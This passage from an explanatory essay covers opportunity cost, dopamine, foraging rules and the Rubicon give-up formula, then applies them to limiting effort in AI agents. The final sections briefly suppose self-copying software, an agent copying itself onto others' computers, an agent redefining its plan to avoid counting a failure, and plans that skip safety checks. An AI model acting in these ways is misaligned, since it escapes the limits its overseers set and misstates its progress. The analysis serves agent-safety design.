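Acting quickly takes more effort, so the model charges C/τ for haste, where τ is the time the action takes and C sets how costly haste is. While the rat is busy with one action it can't do anything else, so it also loses the reward it could have earned in that time. The model charges for this at the average reward rate, R, which is the rat's reward per unit of time after subtracting its effort costs. The two charges add up to:

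cost = C/τ + Rτ

Taking slightly longer saves haste at a rate of C/τ² and loses reward at a rate of R. The cost is lowest when these are equal, which gives:

best time = √(C/R)

With C at 4, the costs look like this:

| Time taken (τ) | Cost of haste | Total cost if R = 1 | Total cost if R = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 17 |

Raising R from 1 to 4 cuts the best time from 2 to 1, because in the appendix of *Tonic dopamine* the best time is inversely proportional to the square root of R. The main text describes it as inversely proportional to R itself.

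R also depends on how the rat behaves. If pressing takes up all its time and each press earns a reward worth u on average, then R = (u − C/τ)/τ. Combining this with the formula for the best time gives τ = 2C/u and R = u²/(4C). If C is 4, a rat that earns 4 per press should spend 2 seconds on each press, and R is 1. If hunger doubles the value of the food to 8, the rat should spend 1 second, and R rises to 4.

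Niv (2007) explains in *Cost, Benefit, Tonic, Phasic* that the same R applies to everything the rat does, because a slow action delays every later reward as well as its own. A hungry rat should therefore also groom faster to get back to the lever sooner, even though grooming earns no food. Real hungry rats do perform all their actions faster, and the model explains this apparent waste of energy.

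### When to leave

In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov worked out when an animal should leave a food source that is running out. His rule, the marginal value theorem, is to leave when the source's current yield falls to R, the average yield for the whole environment. Staying another second earns the current yield but delays everything that follows by a second, which loses R.

Suppose a source yields 10e^(−t/5) units of food per second after t seconds. The yield starts at 10 and falls to R at:

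leaving time = 5 ln(10/R)

If R is 2, the animal should leave after about 8.0 seconds, having eaten 40 of the 50 units the source could provide. If R is 4, it should leave after about 4.6 seconds, having eaten 30. The uneaten food doesn't matter, because the animal can get food faster elsewhere.

R includes the time an animal spends traveling between sources. If every source is the same, an R of 2 corresponds to journeys of about 12 seconds, and an R of 4 to journeys of about 3 seconds. An animal should therefore switch sources more often when the journeys are shorter.

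### Why one setting can't limit both

The next table applies both rules to the same agent, with C at 4. The rules come from separate models, so combining them gives only a rough guide. When the agent works at its best speed, C/τ² = R. Its cost of haste is therefore R per second, and the last column multiplies R by the time it stays.

| R | Seconds per action | Actions per minute | Seconds before leaving | Total cost of haste |
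|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 30 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 42 | 8.0 | 16.1 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 60 | 4.6 | 18.3 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 85 | 1.1 | 8.9 |

Raising R from 2 to 4 shortens the agent's stay by 43 percent, but the agent works so much faster that its total cost from working quickly rises. An engineer who raised the cost of time to keep an agent from fixating on a goal would get shorter, more intense pursuits. Lowering that cost would produce a slow agent that rarely stopped.

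Raising the cost of haste, C, slows the agent down, but it also makes the agent more persistent if the agent learns R from its own experience. For the rat that earns 4 per press, doubling C from 4 to 8 doubles the time per press from 2 seconds to 4, and R falls from 1 to 0.5. By Charnov's rule, an agent whose R had fallen that far would stay at the source for 15.0 seconds instead of 11.5. The engineer would have to hold R fixed, or correct for the change, to slow the agent without making it more persistent.

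### Whether tonic dopamine carries the average reward rate

Niv and colleagues proposed that the brain uses tonic dopamine, probably in the nucleus accumbens, as its measure of R. If they are right, dopamine drugs can change an animal's cost of time.

*Safety out of control*, a review of dopamine and defensive behavior, points out that reward prediction errors averaged over time equal the average reward rate, R. Suppose a rat goes back and forth between a lever, which it values at 0.2, and a full food tray, which it values at 0.6. Moving from the lever to the tray gives an error of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Eating a pellet worth 1 and going back to the lever gives an error of 1 + 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.6. The errors add up to 1, the same as the reward, because the learned values cancel out over the loop. If phasic dopamine bursts signal these errors and some of the dopamine lingers, its background level could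 follow R automatically.

That can't be the whole mechanism, as Niv and colleagues acknowledge. A rat that has just become hungry should speed up before it has eaten anything, so R would have to rise before the extra reward arrived. The brain also has partly separate controls for tonic and phasic dopamine.

The simulation of dopamine loss cuts R to 40 percent of its normal value. By the formula, each press should then take about 1.6 times as long. This slowdown reproduces the finding that dopamine loss matters more when a pellet requires more presses, without making any press more costly. If a healthy rat takes 1 second to press and 5 seconds to eat, it will make 300 presses in half an hour when every press earns a pellet. The slower rat will make about 274, or 9 percent fewer, because eating takes up most of the session for both. When a pellet takes 16 presses, the healthy rat will make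 about 1,370 presses and the slower rat about 950, or 31 percent fewer.

The timing of real presses only partly supports this. The model predicts slower pressing on every schedule, but the dopamine-depleting drug described in the first section slowed presses within a run only slightly and mostly added long pauses. A lower R also doesn't explain why rats with little dopamine stop climbing barriers. Niv and colleagues attribute that to weaker phasic signals, which would make the rats gradually learn a lower value for the larger reward. They predict that a rat should still climb on the first trial after losing dopamine, but slowly.

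### Average reward and response speed

*What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* describes a 2013 experiment by Beierholm and colleagues in which people had to spot the odd one out for a reward. As Niv's model predicts, they responded faster when the average reward rate was higher, and this relationship was stronger in people who had taken levodopa than in those who had taken a placebo.

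*Opposing effects of reward and punishment on human vigor* (Griffiths and Beierholm, 2017) reports that the average rate of punishment had the opposite effect. People sped up when they faced an immediate threat of punishment but slowed down as the average rate of punishment rose. Slowing down reduces the number of punishments if acting brings them.

The most direct test in people went against the theory. In *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016), healthy volunteers took levodopa or a placebo before two tasks that required force. Using more force finished the first task sooner, while the second had a fixed duration but paid more for greater force. If levodopa raised the cost of time, it should have made people use more force in the first task, but it did so only in the second. In a model fitted to their behavior, levodopa changed how much effort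 a given reward was worth, but not the opportunity cost.

Measuring speed alone could not have shown this, because the best time depends on the ratio of C to R. Cutting C from 4 to 1 has the same effect as raising R from 1 to 4, so an experimenter who saw only that a drug made people faster wouldn't know whether it had made haste less costly or time more valuable.

Grogan, Sandhu and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine promotes instrumental motivation, but reduces reward-related vigour*, separated two reasons for moving quickly in people with Parkinson's disease. Patients moved their eyes to a target for a reward that either depended on their performance or was guaranteed. Dopamine medication sped up eye movements for rewards that patients had to earn, but not for guaranteed ones. On Niv's account, a guaranteed reward should also speed people up, especially when they have more dopamine, because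 it makes the environment richer.

In *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements*, animals had to wait before licking for a reward and tended to lose it if they licked too early. When their average reward rate was higher, their baseline dopamine signals were lower and they licked later. In other tasks, where acting sooner brings more chances at reward, dopamine between trials rose with the average reward rate. Baseline dopamine in these experiments seems to follow how soon the animal will act, which matches the average reward rate only when acting sooner brings more reward.

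Recent work in mice supports one part of the theory, that steady dopamine matters for vigor. In *Subsecond dopamine fluctuations do not specify the vigor of ongoing actions*, Liu, Melani and colleagues (2025) trained mice to press a weighted lever for water. On about 30 percent of trials, they used light to silence dopamine neurons for two seconds or activate them for one. Neither changed the speed or size of the presses. The same mice pressed faster and further when a reward required a bigger press, so the test could detect a change in vigor.

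Liu and colleagues also destroyed dopamine neurons on the side of the brain opposite the pressing limb, which weakened the presses. Levodopa restored their strength. It raised the steady level of dopamine without bringing back the brief fluctuations, so the fluctuations can't be necessary for strong presses. This counts against the suggestion in *Rapid dopaminergic signatures in movement* that fast dopamine signals explain why people speed up or slow down mid-reach after a prediction error, though that experiment tested people reaching, not mice pressing. But steady dopamine could be necessary for vigorous movement without tracking the reward rate R, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether it did.

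Dopamine also changes over the course of a task, whereas R should not. Frank describes many experiments in which dopamine rises gradually as an animal gets closer to its goal. If that rise were an increase in the cost of time, it would give the animal more reason to leave other things undone and move quickly, but by Charnov's rule it would also make the animal more likely to quit just before it succeeded. Frank interprets the rise as giving more weight to benefits than to costs, which would help the animal finish.

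The average reward rate and dopamine both clearly affect how fast people and animals act. The evidence that dopamine does so by representing the average reward rate is much weaker.

### Collecting milk on rich and poor farms

Leaving times are a better test than speed, because Charnov's rule depends on R and not on the cost of haste. In *Dopamine Modulates Dynamic Decision-Making during Foraging*, Le Heron, Kolling and colleagues (2020) paid people for the milk they collected from fields of cows in a computer game. Milk filled a bucket quickly at first, then more and more slowly. Players could move to a new field at any time, but the walk took six seconds, during which they collected nothing.

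Players spent about ten minutes on each of two farms, and a colored border on the screen showed which one they were on. On the rich farm, half the fields were high-yield, 30 percent were medium and 20 percent were low. The poor farm had these proportions reversed. The same field could appear on either farm, so the experimenters could change R without changing the yield in front of the player.

In the first experiment, 39 young adults left fields an average of 3.6 seconds later on the poor farm than on the rich one. Charnov's rule predicts that the rate of filling at which players leave should differ by 3.30 between the farms, and it differed by 3.33. But players stayed too long everywhere, by an average of 8.0 seconds. They lost only about a tenth of the milk they could have collected. Overstaying also lowered their actual R, which would justify only about 1.5 of those extra seconds. Other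 animals overstay too. People seem to adjust well to changes in the cost of time but give it too little weight overall.

In the second experiment, 29 older adults played once after taking cabergoline, a drug that stimulates D2 receptors, and once after a placebo. Cabergoline reduced the difference in leaving times between the farms (p = 0.023). On cabergoline, people left fields 1.2 seconds earlier on the poor farm and 0.3 seconds earlier on the rich farm. The drug did not significantly change how much they adjusted to each field's yield.

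Le Heron and colleagues conclude that dopamine affects the opportunity cost rather than the value of the reward at hand. Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. They write in the abstract that people on cabergoline left patches on poor farms "much earlier", but the 1.2-second change was not statistically significant on its own (p = 0.09), and neither was the drug's overall effect on leaving times (p = 0.18).

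The pattern also doesn't quite fit a drug that raises R. When yields fall exponentially, as they did in the game, multiplying R by the same factor shortens every stay by the same number of seconds. In the earlier example, doubling R shortens each stay by about 3.5 seconds. If cabergoline multiplied R, it should therefore have shortened stays equally on both farms. Adding a fixed amount to R would shorten stays more on the poor farm, but only slightly, because R differed between the farms by less than a fifth. Le Heron and colleagues suggest that the drug may have less effect when rewards are already high. It could also have made people treat the two farms as more alike.

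They cite a similar experiment in people with Parkinson's disease, who stayed longer at each source when they were off their medication. This fits the idea that less dopamine means a lower cost of time. It also shows why dopamine's effects on time and effort need to be treated separately. Rats that lose dopamine stop working hard for food and take easier food instead, yet patients who lack it are slower to leave a source that is running out. Staying in the milk game takes hardly any effort, so a higher effort cost would not make anyone leave. A designer who represented dopamine as a single setting might find that lowering it made an agent abandon difficult goals but linger on easy ones that had stopped yielding rewards.

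Le Heron and colleagues suggest that this could contribute to apathy. Someone who always underestimates what else is available might never find it worth switching from what they are doing, even if they are doing very little. The researchers note that nobody has tested this idea.

### Mental effort as a signal of opportunity cost

Robert Kurzban, Angela Duckworth and colleagues extended opportunity cost to thinking in *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance* (2013). Attention and working memory can serve only a few tasks at a time, so using them for one task means not using them for the next-best one. Kurzban and colleagues propose that people experience this cost as a feeling of mental effort, which pushes them to switch when something else would be more worthwhile.

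If reading a contract is worth 6 units a minute to someone and the best other use of their attention is worth 2, continuing should feel fairly easy. If a friend then sends a message and the alternative is now worth 7, reading the same contract should feel like hard work, even though the contract hasn't changed and the reader hasn't run out of anything. This account of effort was partly a reply to the theory that self-control uses up a limited supply of energy or willpower.

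This opportunity cost differs from the one in Niv's model, where R is an average over everything the animal does. Kurzban and colleagues use the value of the best available alternative. For the person with the contract, the average might stay at 3 all afternoon while the alternative jumps from 2 to 7. An agent that followed the average would be slower to notice a new opportunity but harder to distract.

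As with the N-back task, the theory can explain why harder versions feel more effortful only if they leave less room for other thoughts. Testing this requires an independent measure of how much room each version takes up, because without one the theory could explain any result.

Boredom is another difficulty for the theory. Watching a blank wall has a high opportunity cost, since almost anything else would be better, but most people would call it boring rather than effortful. The theory could treat boredom and effort as two signals of the same cost, boredom when attention is idle and effort when it is busy. But then opportunity cost alone doesn't determine what effort feels like.

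The theory also requires the brain to estimate the value of what it could be doing instead. Working out the value of every alternative would take attention. A running average such as R would be easier to keep, but it couldn't explain why a particular message on a phone makes work harder.

The proposal is useful to a designer even if it is wrong about feelings. It describes an agent whose reluctance to continue depends entirely on its alternatives. Without alternatives, the agent would have no reluctance, so this kind of cost would not restrain a system with only one goal.

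### A system that can copy itself

Time is costly in all these models because an animal can do only a few things at once. Applying the models to software that can copy itself or run tasks in parallel is speculative, but doing so suggests that opportunity costs would restrain such software less than they restrain an animal.

If a system could start new copies for free, continuing with one job would not stop it from doing any other, so the opportunity cost of continuing would be zero. With R at zero, a system following Charnov's rule would never leave the source in the earlier example, because the source's yield keeps shrinking but never quite reaches zero.

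Real copies need processors, memory and electricity, so the opportunity cost of a job is the value of the best other use of those resources. If a system has ten processors and only eight worthwhile jobs, two processors are idle, and stopping a job frees a processor that no other job needs. If it has twelve worthwhile jobs, two have to wait, and keeping a processor on an old job prevents a waiting job from using it.

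The option to rent more processors would weaken the limit again. Suppose a job yields 10e^(−t/5) per hour after t hours, and a waiting job would earn 4 per hour on the same processor. A system with a fixed number of processors should switch after 4.6 hours. If it can rent another processor for 2 an hour, it can start the waiting job without stopping the first, so it should run the first for 8.0 hours. If the rent is 0.5 an hour, it should run the first for 15 hours. Cheaper computing would make the system more persistent without any change to its goals or its effort price.

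Copying the agent would also weaken the cost of haste. With C at 4, one agent that must finish ten actions in ten seconds has a second for each, at a total cost of 40. Ten copies could each spend ten seconds on a single action, at a total cost of 4. If the work could be divided, a cost that slowed each copy would do little to slow the whole system.

Some resources are harder to multiply. Ten copies of an agent have to take turns if they all need the same laboratory robot or the same person's approval, so an hour of the robot's or person's time still has an opportunity cost.

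An engineer would also have to decide whose average reward rate to use. If ten copies each earn 2 an hour, each copy's own R is 2 and the system's is 20. A copy that used the system's total would refuse a job that starts at 10 an hour, even though that is five times what the copies usually earn. A copy that used its own average might stay too long on a job while a much better one waited for a processor. To apply Charnov's rule sensibly, each copy would need to know what its processor could earn on the next-best job, and that would change whenever another copy started or finished.

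## Deciding when to give up

An agent that follows Charnov's rule has to know how much it could earn elsewhere. It could instead remember what it expected when it started pursuing a goal, and give up if things go much worse. Randall O'Reilly's group has built this idea into a brain-based model of motivation called Rubicon, which includes a formula for the chance that an agent gives up at each step. An engineer could copy the formula into software fairly directly. But the formula makes the agent slow to quit, and effort often has little influence on the result.

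### Learning what to expect

Rubicon contains an older model, PVLV (Primary Value, Learned Value), which explains when dopamine neurons fire in bursts and when they pause. O'Reilly, Frank and colleagues proposed it in *PVLV* as an alternative to models like Morita and Kato's, in which value passes back from a reward one step at a time. Its primary value system learns to expect the reward itself, and a separate learned value system learns about the cues that come before the reward. *A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine* (Mollick, Hazy and colleagues, 2020) assigns the learned value system to the amygdala, which triggers dopamine bursts.

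Suppose a tone always comes before a pellet worth 1, and the learning rate is 0.5. Over three pairings, the primary value system's expectation rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. The pellet therefore causes a smaller dopamine burst each time, while the tone starts to cause one. If no pellet follows the fourth tone, the prediction error is 0 − 0.875 = −0.875, and the dopamine neurons pause. In the model, the lateral habenula, a small brain region that can suppress dopamine, produces this pause.

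PVLV explains what an animal learns when a reward arrives or fails to arrive, but it has no rule for how long to keep trying when the reward is late. Rubicon adds such a rule, among other things.

### Choosing a goal and committing to it

The psychologists Heinz Heckhausen and Peter Gollwitzer proposed the original Rubicon theory in 1987. They named it after the river that Julius Caesar crossed with his army, committing himself to civil war. O'Reilly's group independently developed a similar theory and describes it on the *Rubicon* page of its online textbook, *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*.

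In this theory, an agent compares its options cautiously before it commits to a goal, and favors the one with the best ratio of benefit to cost. Once it has committed, progress toward the goal dominates its values (*Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, 2014).

Several brain regions take part in the choice. The orbitofrontal cortex represents the outcome, such as food. The ACC predicts what the plan will cost in time and energy, and the prelimbic cortex combines that cost with the benefit. If the combined value is high enough, the basal ganglia (a group of deeper structures that includes the striatum) let the prefrontal cortex store the plan with its expected outcome and cost. The agent can then compare its progress against those expectations.

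O'Reilly's group gives two main reasons for building commitment into an agent. One is that small errors add up. If an agent chooses afresh at every step and has a 5 percent chance of abandoning the plan each time, it will complete a 20-step plan only about 36 percent of the time. The other is that half-hearted attempts are hard to learn from, because an agent that fails can't tell whether the plan was bad or it didn't try hard enough.

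The evidence from everyday life is weaker. The group argues that procrastination reflects caution about committing, and that disappointment after a failure shows people had committed. But people may also put off a tax return because the work is unpleasant now and the benefit comes later. An ordinary prediction error would explain the disappointment even without a special state of commitment.

Commitment can also make the agent ignore a better opportunity. The group's model limits this risk by keeping goals short. They last seconds to minutes, and longer plans serve as context for choosing the next goal. Giving up therefore ends only the current step. An agent with a year-long plan could abandon a hundred approaches to it and still try another.

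### The formula for giving up

The group publishes its code in the emer/axon repository on GitHub, and pkg.go.dev hosts documentation generated from it. At each step of a pursuit, the software adds up the reasons to continue and the reasons to give up, then calculates:

P(give up) = 1/(1 + Wcontinue/Wgiveup)

The two W's are the total weights for continuing and for giving up. If they are equal, the probability is 0.5.

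One part of each weight is the utility term, which compares the expected benefit with the costs so far. On that term alone, a benefit of 8 and a cost of 2 give a probability of giving up of 1/(1 + 8/2) = 0.2. If the cost rises to 8, the probability rises to 0.5. If the agent then raises its estimate of the benefit to 80, the probability falls to about 0.09, although nothing outside the agent has changed.

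The costs in this formula are the time and effort the agent has already spent on the goal, whereas the subtraction in the first section used the cost of the work still to come. By that subtraction, a rat that has made 94 of 95 presses should make the last one because so little work remains. Rubicon's utility term instead counts the 94 presses against continuing. This is the reverse of the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people continue because they have already spent a lot. It could make an agent quit just before it succeeds, but it also makes the pressure to stop grow as a pursuit drags on.

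The other two terms can offset this:

| Term | Reason to continue | Reason to give up | Default multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | Expected benefit | Time and effort spent so far | 1 |
| Timing | The reward isn't due yet and the prediction is still changing | The reward is due and the prediction has settled | 2 |
| Progress | The goal is getting closer | The goal is getting farther away | 1 |

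For timing, the model uses the ventral striatum's prediction of when the reward will come. S is the total prediction so far and V is how much the prediction is still varying, both scaled from 0 to 1. Timing adds 2 × S × (1 − V) to the weight for giving up and 2 × (1 − S) × V to the weight for continuing. For progress, the agent estimates how many steps away the goal is and keeps a running average of how fast that number is falling.

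Suppose the expected benefit is 0.8 and the cost stays at 0.4. Early in the pursuit, S is 0.2 and V is 0.8. Once the reward is overdue, S is 1 and V is 0. Suppose also that each step toward the goal adds 1 to the weight for continuing, and each step away adds 1 to the weight for giving up.

| Stage | Weight for continuing | Weight for giving up | P(give up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, getting closer | 0.8 + 1.28 + 1 = 3.08 | 0.4 + 0.08 = 0.48 | 0.13 |
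| Overdue, still getting closer | 0.8 + 0 + 1 = 1.8 | 0.4 + 2 = 2.4 | 0.57 |
| Overdue, no progress | 0.8 | 0.4 + 2 = 2.4 | 0.75 |
| Overdue, moving away | 0.8 | 0.4 + 2 + 1 = 3.4 | 0.81 |

Timing makes the biggest difference in this example. Raising the effort cost to 1, the top of its normalized scale, would increase the probability in the first row only from 0.13 to 0.26, so it would do little to make the agent stop sooner.

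The timing term helps only if the agent has learned when to expect the reward. For a completely new goal, S and V could both be zero, and timing would then contribute nothing. If the agent also made no progress, the probability of giving up would be 0.33 at an effort cost of 0.4 and 0.56 at a cost of 1. Effort matters more in this case, but the agent can easily offset it. Believing that it is getting closer by just 0.3 steps at a time lowers the probability at the maximum cost to 0.48.

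The formula also has no term for what else is available. In the milk-collecting task described in the previous section, people left the same field sooner on the rich farm than on the poor one. An agent using this formula would be equally likely to leave on either farm unless its costs or expectations differed between them.

### A bias toward continuing

The difference between 0.48 and 0.56 matters because the software ignores any probability below a threshold, which is 0.5 by default. An agent with a 0.2 chance of quitting at each step is therefore certain to last ten steps, whereas it would have an 11 percent chance without the threshold. Once the probability rises above 0.5, the agent usually quits within a step or two.

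Commitment also makes the agent harder to distract. New cues normally trigger acetylcholine, which opens a window for choosing a goal. By default, a fully active goal reduces this response by 80 percent, so the agent is less likely to notice something better, though actual rewards can still trigger it.

Giving up also affects learning. It triggers a dip in dopamine, which the group compares to disappointment, and the agent becomes less likely to take up similar goals. This is useful if the goal was a bad one, but it means the agent has to register a failure to stop.

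In principle, an agent could avoid registering a failure by expanding its plan. Suppose a simulated rat reaches the end of a corridor and finds no food. It could give up and learn that the corridor was a poor choice, or it could decide that the plan had always been to search the whole building, so that the empty corridor no longer counts as a failure. The new plan has a larger expected benefit and a later deadline, and exploring each room looks like progress, so all three terms favor continuing.

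The earlier jump in benefit from 8 to 80 shows how this could work, though the software limits such jumps by compressing benefits with the formula 1 − 1/(1 + gain × benefit), which never exceeds 1. With a gain of 1, a benefit of 8 becomes 0.89 and a benefit of 80 becomes 0.99. If a cost of 8 is compressed the same way, the larger estimate lowers the probability of giving up only from 0.5 to 0.47, but that is below the threshold, so the agent still wouldn't quit.

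### What the group has simulated

The formula is part of working software, but much of the theory around it has had little testing. The main simulation puts a virtual rodent in a maze with several arms. According to pkg.go.dev, experimenters can change settings such as the length of each arm, the effort it takes, and the size and probability of the reward at the end. The rodent sees a different cue at the start of each arm and has to learn which arms are worth entering.

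In notes from June 2024, the developers describe 25 runs with six arms, in which the simulated rodent changed its choices only when the arms differed greatly in effort. Real rats are more sensitive to effort and will often switch arms because of a single barrier. The runs suggest that effort only weakly influences which goals the model takes up, as well as when it stops.

Unfinished code may be part of the reason. The simulation's readme on pkg.go.dev, *BOA = BG, OFC, ACC*, lists "rew is not discounted properly" as a to-do item, as does a copy there from February 1, 2025. In the model, effort is supposed to reduce the reward the agent learns from. If the reduction is too small, the agent will learn too little about which arms are hard.

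The simulation also provides little evidence about persistence. According to the readme, the rodent typically runs straight down an arm once it has chosen one. In some trials, a hand-written rule turns the rodent until it faces a cue that matches its current need, then moves it forward until it reaches the reward. Reaching the end of an arm under this rule doesn't show that the rodent can sustain a goal by itself.

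A proper test would sometimes leave out the reward, or lengthen the arm after the rodent had started. The experimenters could then compare where it turned back with where real rats do. The readme and the textbook page describe no such test. The textbook page has only a to-do note where its overview of the biology should cover the habenula. The software has variables for noradrenaline and serotonin, but the documentation marks them as "not yet in use", even though the textbook suggests that noradrenaline helps determine whether an agent perseveres or gives up.

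### The role of the habenula

Computational Cognitive Neuroscience describes the lateral habenula as combining many kinds of information to determine when to give up. Recordings from animals support this fairly well. When animals stopped seeking a reward, their habenula activity stayed high for minutes at a time. Inhibiting the habenula made animals that were already seeking a reward keep going for longer. But it didn't get animals to start again once they had stopped, so the habenula seems to affect persistence more than the decision to begin.

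In these experiments, habenula activity rose when the reward repeatedly failed to come, but also when the animals were sated. Rubicon's formula could account for both. The benefit in the formula depends on the animal's current needs, so if a meal cuts hunger to a fifth, a benefit of 8 falls to 1.6. At a cost of 2, the utility term alone then gives a 0.56 probability of giving up. The learning that follows is harder to explain. If giving up always produces a dip in dopamine and teaches the animal that it failed, an animal that eats until it is full should learn every time that food is disappointing.

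The experimenters found no matching minutes-long change in the dopamine neurons. That doesn't rule out a brief dip at the moment an animal quits, which is what the model predicts. In another experiment, dopamine in mice did dip just before they changed their minds about a choice. Reducing dopamine release made some mice change their minds more often, which suggests the dip can help cause the change of mind. In Rubicon, the dip comes after the agent has given up and mainly affects what it learns.

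The habenula also affects choices before a pursuit starts. In 2014, Colin Stopper and Stan Floresco temporarily inactivated it in rats that were choosing between rewards with different costs, such as a longer wait or a lower chance of getting the reward. The rats became indifferent between the options, though they still preferred a larger reward to a smaller one when both had the same cost. Inactivation should not have caused this indifference if the habenula only ended pursuits.

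The lateral habenula may produce more than one signal. Corniquel, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Multidimensional profiling of heterogeneous lateral habenula subpopulations reveals distinct responses*, found that different groups of its neurons respond differently while an animal pursues a reward. Inactivating the whole region affects all of these groups, which could explain why inactivation changes both choice and persistence.

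### Persevering, exploring and disengaging

An agent that stops pursuing a goal can look for another one or stop trying altogether. Understanding Animal Research's *Animal research deep dive* describes experiments in mice that separated these outcomes. The experimenters used light to control three types of neuron in the median raphe nucleus, a small region in the brainstem:

| Change to the neurons | What the mice did |
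|---|---|
| Suppressing neurons that release GABA, an inhibitory chemical | Kept to their current or familiar goal |
| Activating neurons that release glutamate, an excitatory chemical | Explored other options |
| Suppressing neurons that release serotonin | Disengaged from the task |

Mehran Ahmadlou and colleagues, who published the experiments in 2025, also found that signals from the lateral habenula suppress the serotonin neurons. This supports Rubicon's claim that the habenula can end a pursuit, but the habenula does so through serotonin, which the model leaves out, as well as dopamine.

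Rubicon has no state equivalent to disengaging. An agent that gives up goes back to looking for a goal, and its urgency builds up as it looks. Urgency raises tonic dopamine, which makes the agent more ready to commit to whatever it finds next. Only a reward resets urgency, so an agent that keeps failing should become less and less cautious about what it commits to. By contrast, a mouse with suppressed serotonin neurons stops taking part. A designer who wanted a system to become inactive after giving up would have to add that behavior to the model.

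The three types of neuron also suggest that "persistence" covers more than one process. Two mice might both leave a lever after a minute, one because it has started exploring and the other because it has disengaged. Their breakpoints would be the same, but an experimenter could tell the two cases apart by watching what the mice did next.

### The cingulate cortex during a pursuit

The evidence for the ACC's part in the model is weaker. Rats with ACC damage usually work less, which is hard to explain if the ACC only predicts costs. O'Reilly's group could reply that the ACC also helps hold the goal in place, so damaging it weakens both the commitment and the cost estimate. Researchers would need to simulate a lesion in the model to see which effect is larger.

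Recordings from monkeys raise doubts about the ACC's role in choosing too. In *Neuronal activity in dorsal anterior cingulate cortex during economic choices*, monkeys chose between juices that differed in amount and in the cost of the action required. eLife's evaluation describes the main results as evidence against the idea that the ACC helps evaluate possible actions. The experiment was about choices, so the ACC could still matter once an animal has started work.

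Damage to other frontal areas also affects when people quit. Neuroscience News reports a study of people with brain lesions who had to judge when waiting for a reward was worthwhile. The results suggest the ventromedial prefrontal cortex helps set the basic value of waiting, while the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and the anterior insula help people learn from feedback. People with damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex did as well as healthy people. In the Rubicon model, part of that region holds the current plan, but waiting takes very little planning, so their performance is only weak evidence against the model.

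The most direct human evidence about the cingulate cortex comes from electrical stimulation. In 2013, Josef Parvizi and colleagues described two people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. When the researchers passed a small current through the anterior midcingulate cortex, which many researchers count as part of the ACC, both patients felt that a challenge was coming and were determined to get through it. Their heart rates also rose. When the researchers only pretended to turn on the current, the patients reported no such feelings.

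The two patients described a difficulty ahead and a determination to overcome it, which Parvizi and colleagues called a "will to persevere". The current might have produced the determination directly, which would support the view that the ACC sustains commitment, or it might have produced a signal of high effort cost, to which the brain responded with determination. The patients had no task during the stimulation, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would have kept going for longer. With only two patients, it also can't show how common the effect is.

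The test suggested earlier for a component modeled on the ACC would help here too. An experimenter could stimulate the same area and add extra work either before people chose a task or halfway through it. Asking people only how determined they felt could give the same answer in both cases.

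## Setting limits in an artificial agent

An experimenter can measure a rat's effort by the height of the barrier it climbs or the number of times it presses a lever. Software has no muscles, so an engineer who wants an agent to weigh effort must first define effort, then choose how it affects the agent's decisions and which of these rules the agent can change by learning.

### What counts as effort

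In the blog post *Laziness in AI* (2022), Richard Henage suggested making AI lazy. A reader, Jon Garcia, proposed in a comment that the work be measured as either the physical energy needed to reach a goal or the computation needed to plan it. He imagined an AI that values smiles and could produce them by speaking kindly to people or by wiring up their facial muscles. The wiring would take far more energy, so a lazy AI might choose kind words. Penalizing computation would favor simple plans, which people could follow and respond to more easily.

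But energy is a poor guide to harm. Transferring a million dollars takes no more energy than transferring one dollar. A plan can also be simple because it leaves out safety checks.

Other measures have different gaps:

| Measure | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Planning and running the agent's own code | Work that people or outside services do for the agent |
| Elapsed time | How long a pursuit lasts | Extra work from copies running at the same time |
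| Actions, such as using a tool | How often the agent affects something outside itself | How much each action changes |
| Money and other outside resources | Purchases, rented computers and paid labor | Anything the agent gets free |

An engineer could combine processor time, actions and spending into one measure of effort. Suppose each processor-hour counts as 1 unit, and each action and each dollar counts as 0.1. The agent works for two hours on one processor, runs ten copies for an hour each, takes 30 actions and spends $50. The total is 2 + 10 + 3 + 5 = 20 units. If the engineer counts only the original agent's processor time, the total is 2. With an effort price (λ) of 1.5, the job's effort cost is 30 on the full count and 3 on the narrow one. If the expected reward is 18, the agent should refuse the job on the full count but accept it on the narrow one.

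Counting everything is difficult too. If the agent writes a useful program and a thousand people run it, the engineer probably doesn't want to count all their computing against the agent's limit. But if the agent starts a copy of itself on someone else's computer, the copy's computing should count. *Unoptimised vs anti-optimised* similarly argues that when a design is supposed to do less than its best, the engineer has to add a precise and general pressure against optimizing, rather than just remove the pressure to optimize.

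### Six ways to limit work

Once the engineer has a measure of effort, the earlier experiments and models suggest several ways to use it:

| Mechanism | What it limits | Closest finding in animals or people | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed effort price | How much work the agent accepts for a given reward | Rats that lose dopamine press far less when each pellet takes many presses | A larger reward justifies more work |
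| Learned cost estimate | Which jobs look worth starting | People learn by trial and error which options take less effort | An agent that avoids a job never corrects an overestimate |
| Weight on benefits | How strongly any reward motivates the agent | Methylphenidate seems to make benefits count for more in people with low dopamine | A lower weight also makes choices between equally easy jobs less reliable |
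| Cost on time | How long the agent stays with one goal | People left the same field sooner on a rich farm than on a poor one | The agent also works faster, and copying itself weakens the cost |
| Give-up rule | How long the agent continues without progress | Habenula activity stays high after animals stop seeking a reward | The agent judges its own progress |
| Effort budget | Total work, whatever the reward | Rodents adjust to how many presses they have to spend | The agent may have to stop at a bad moment |

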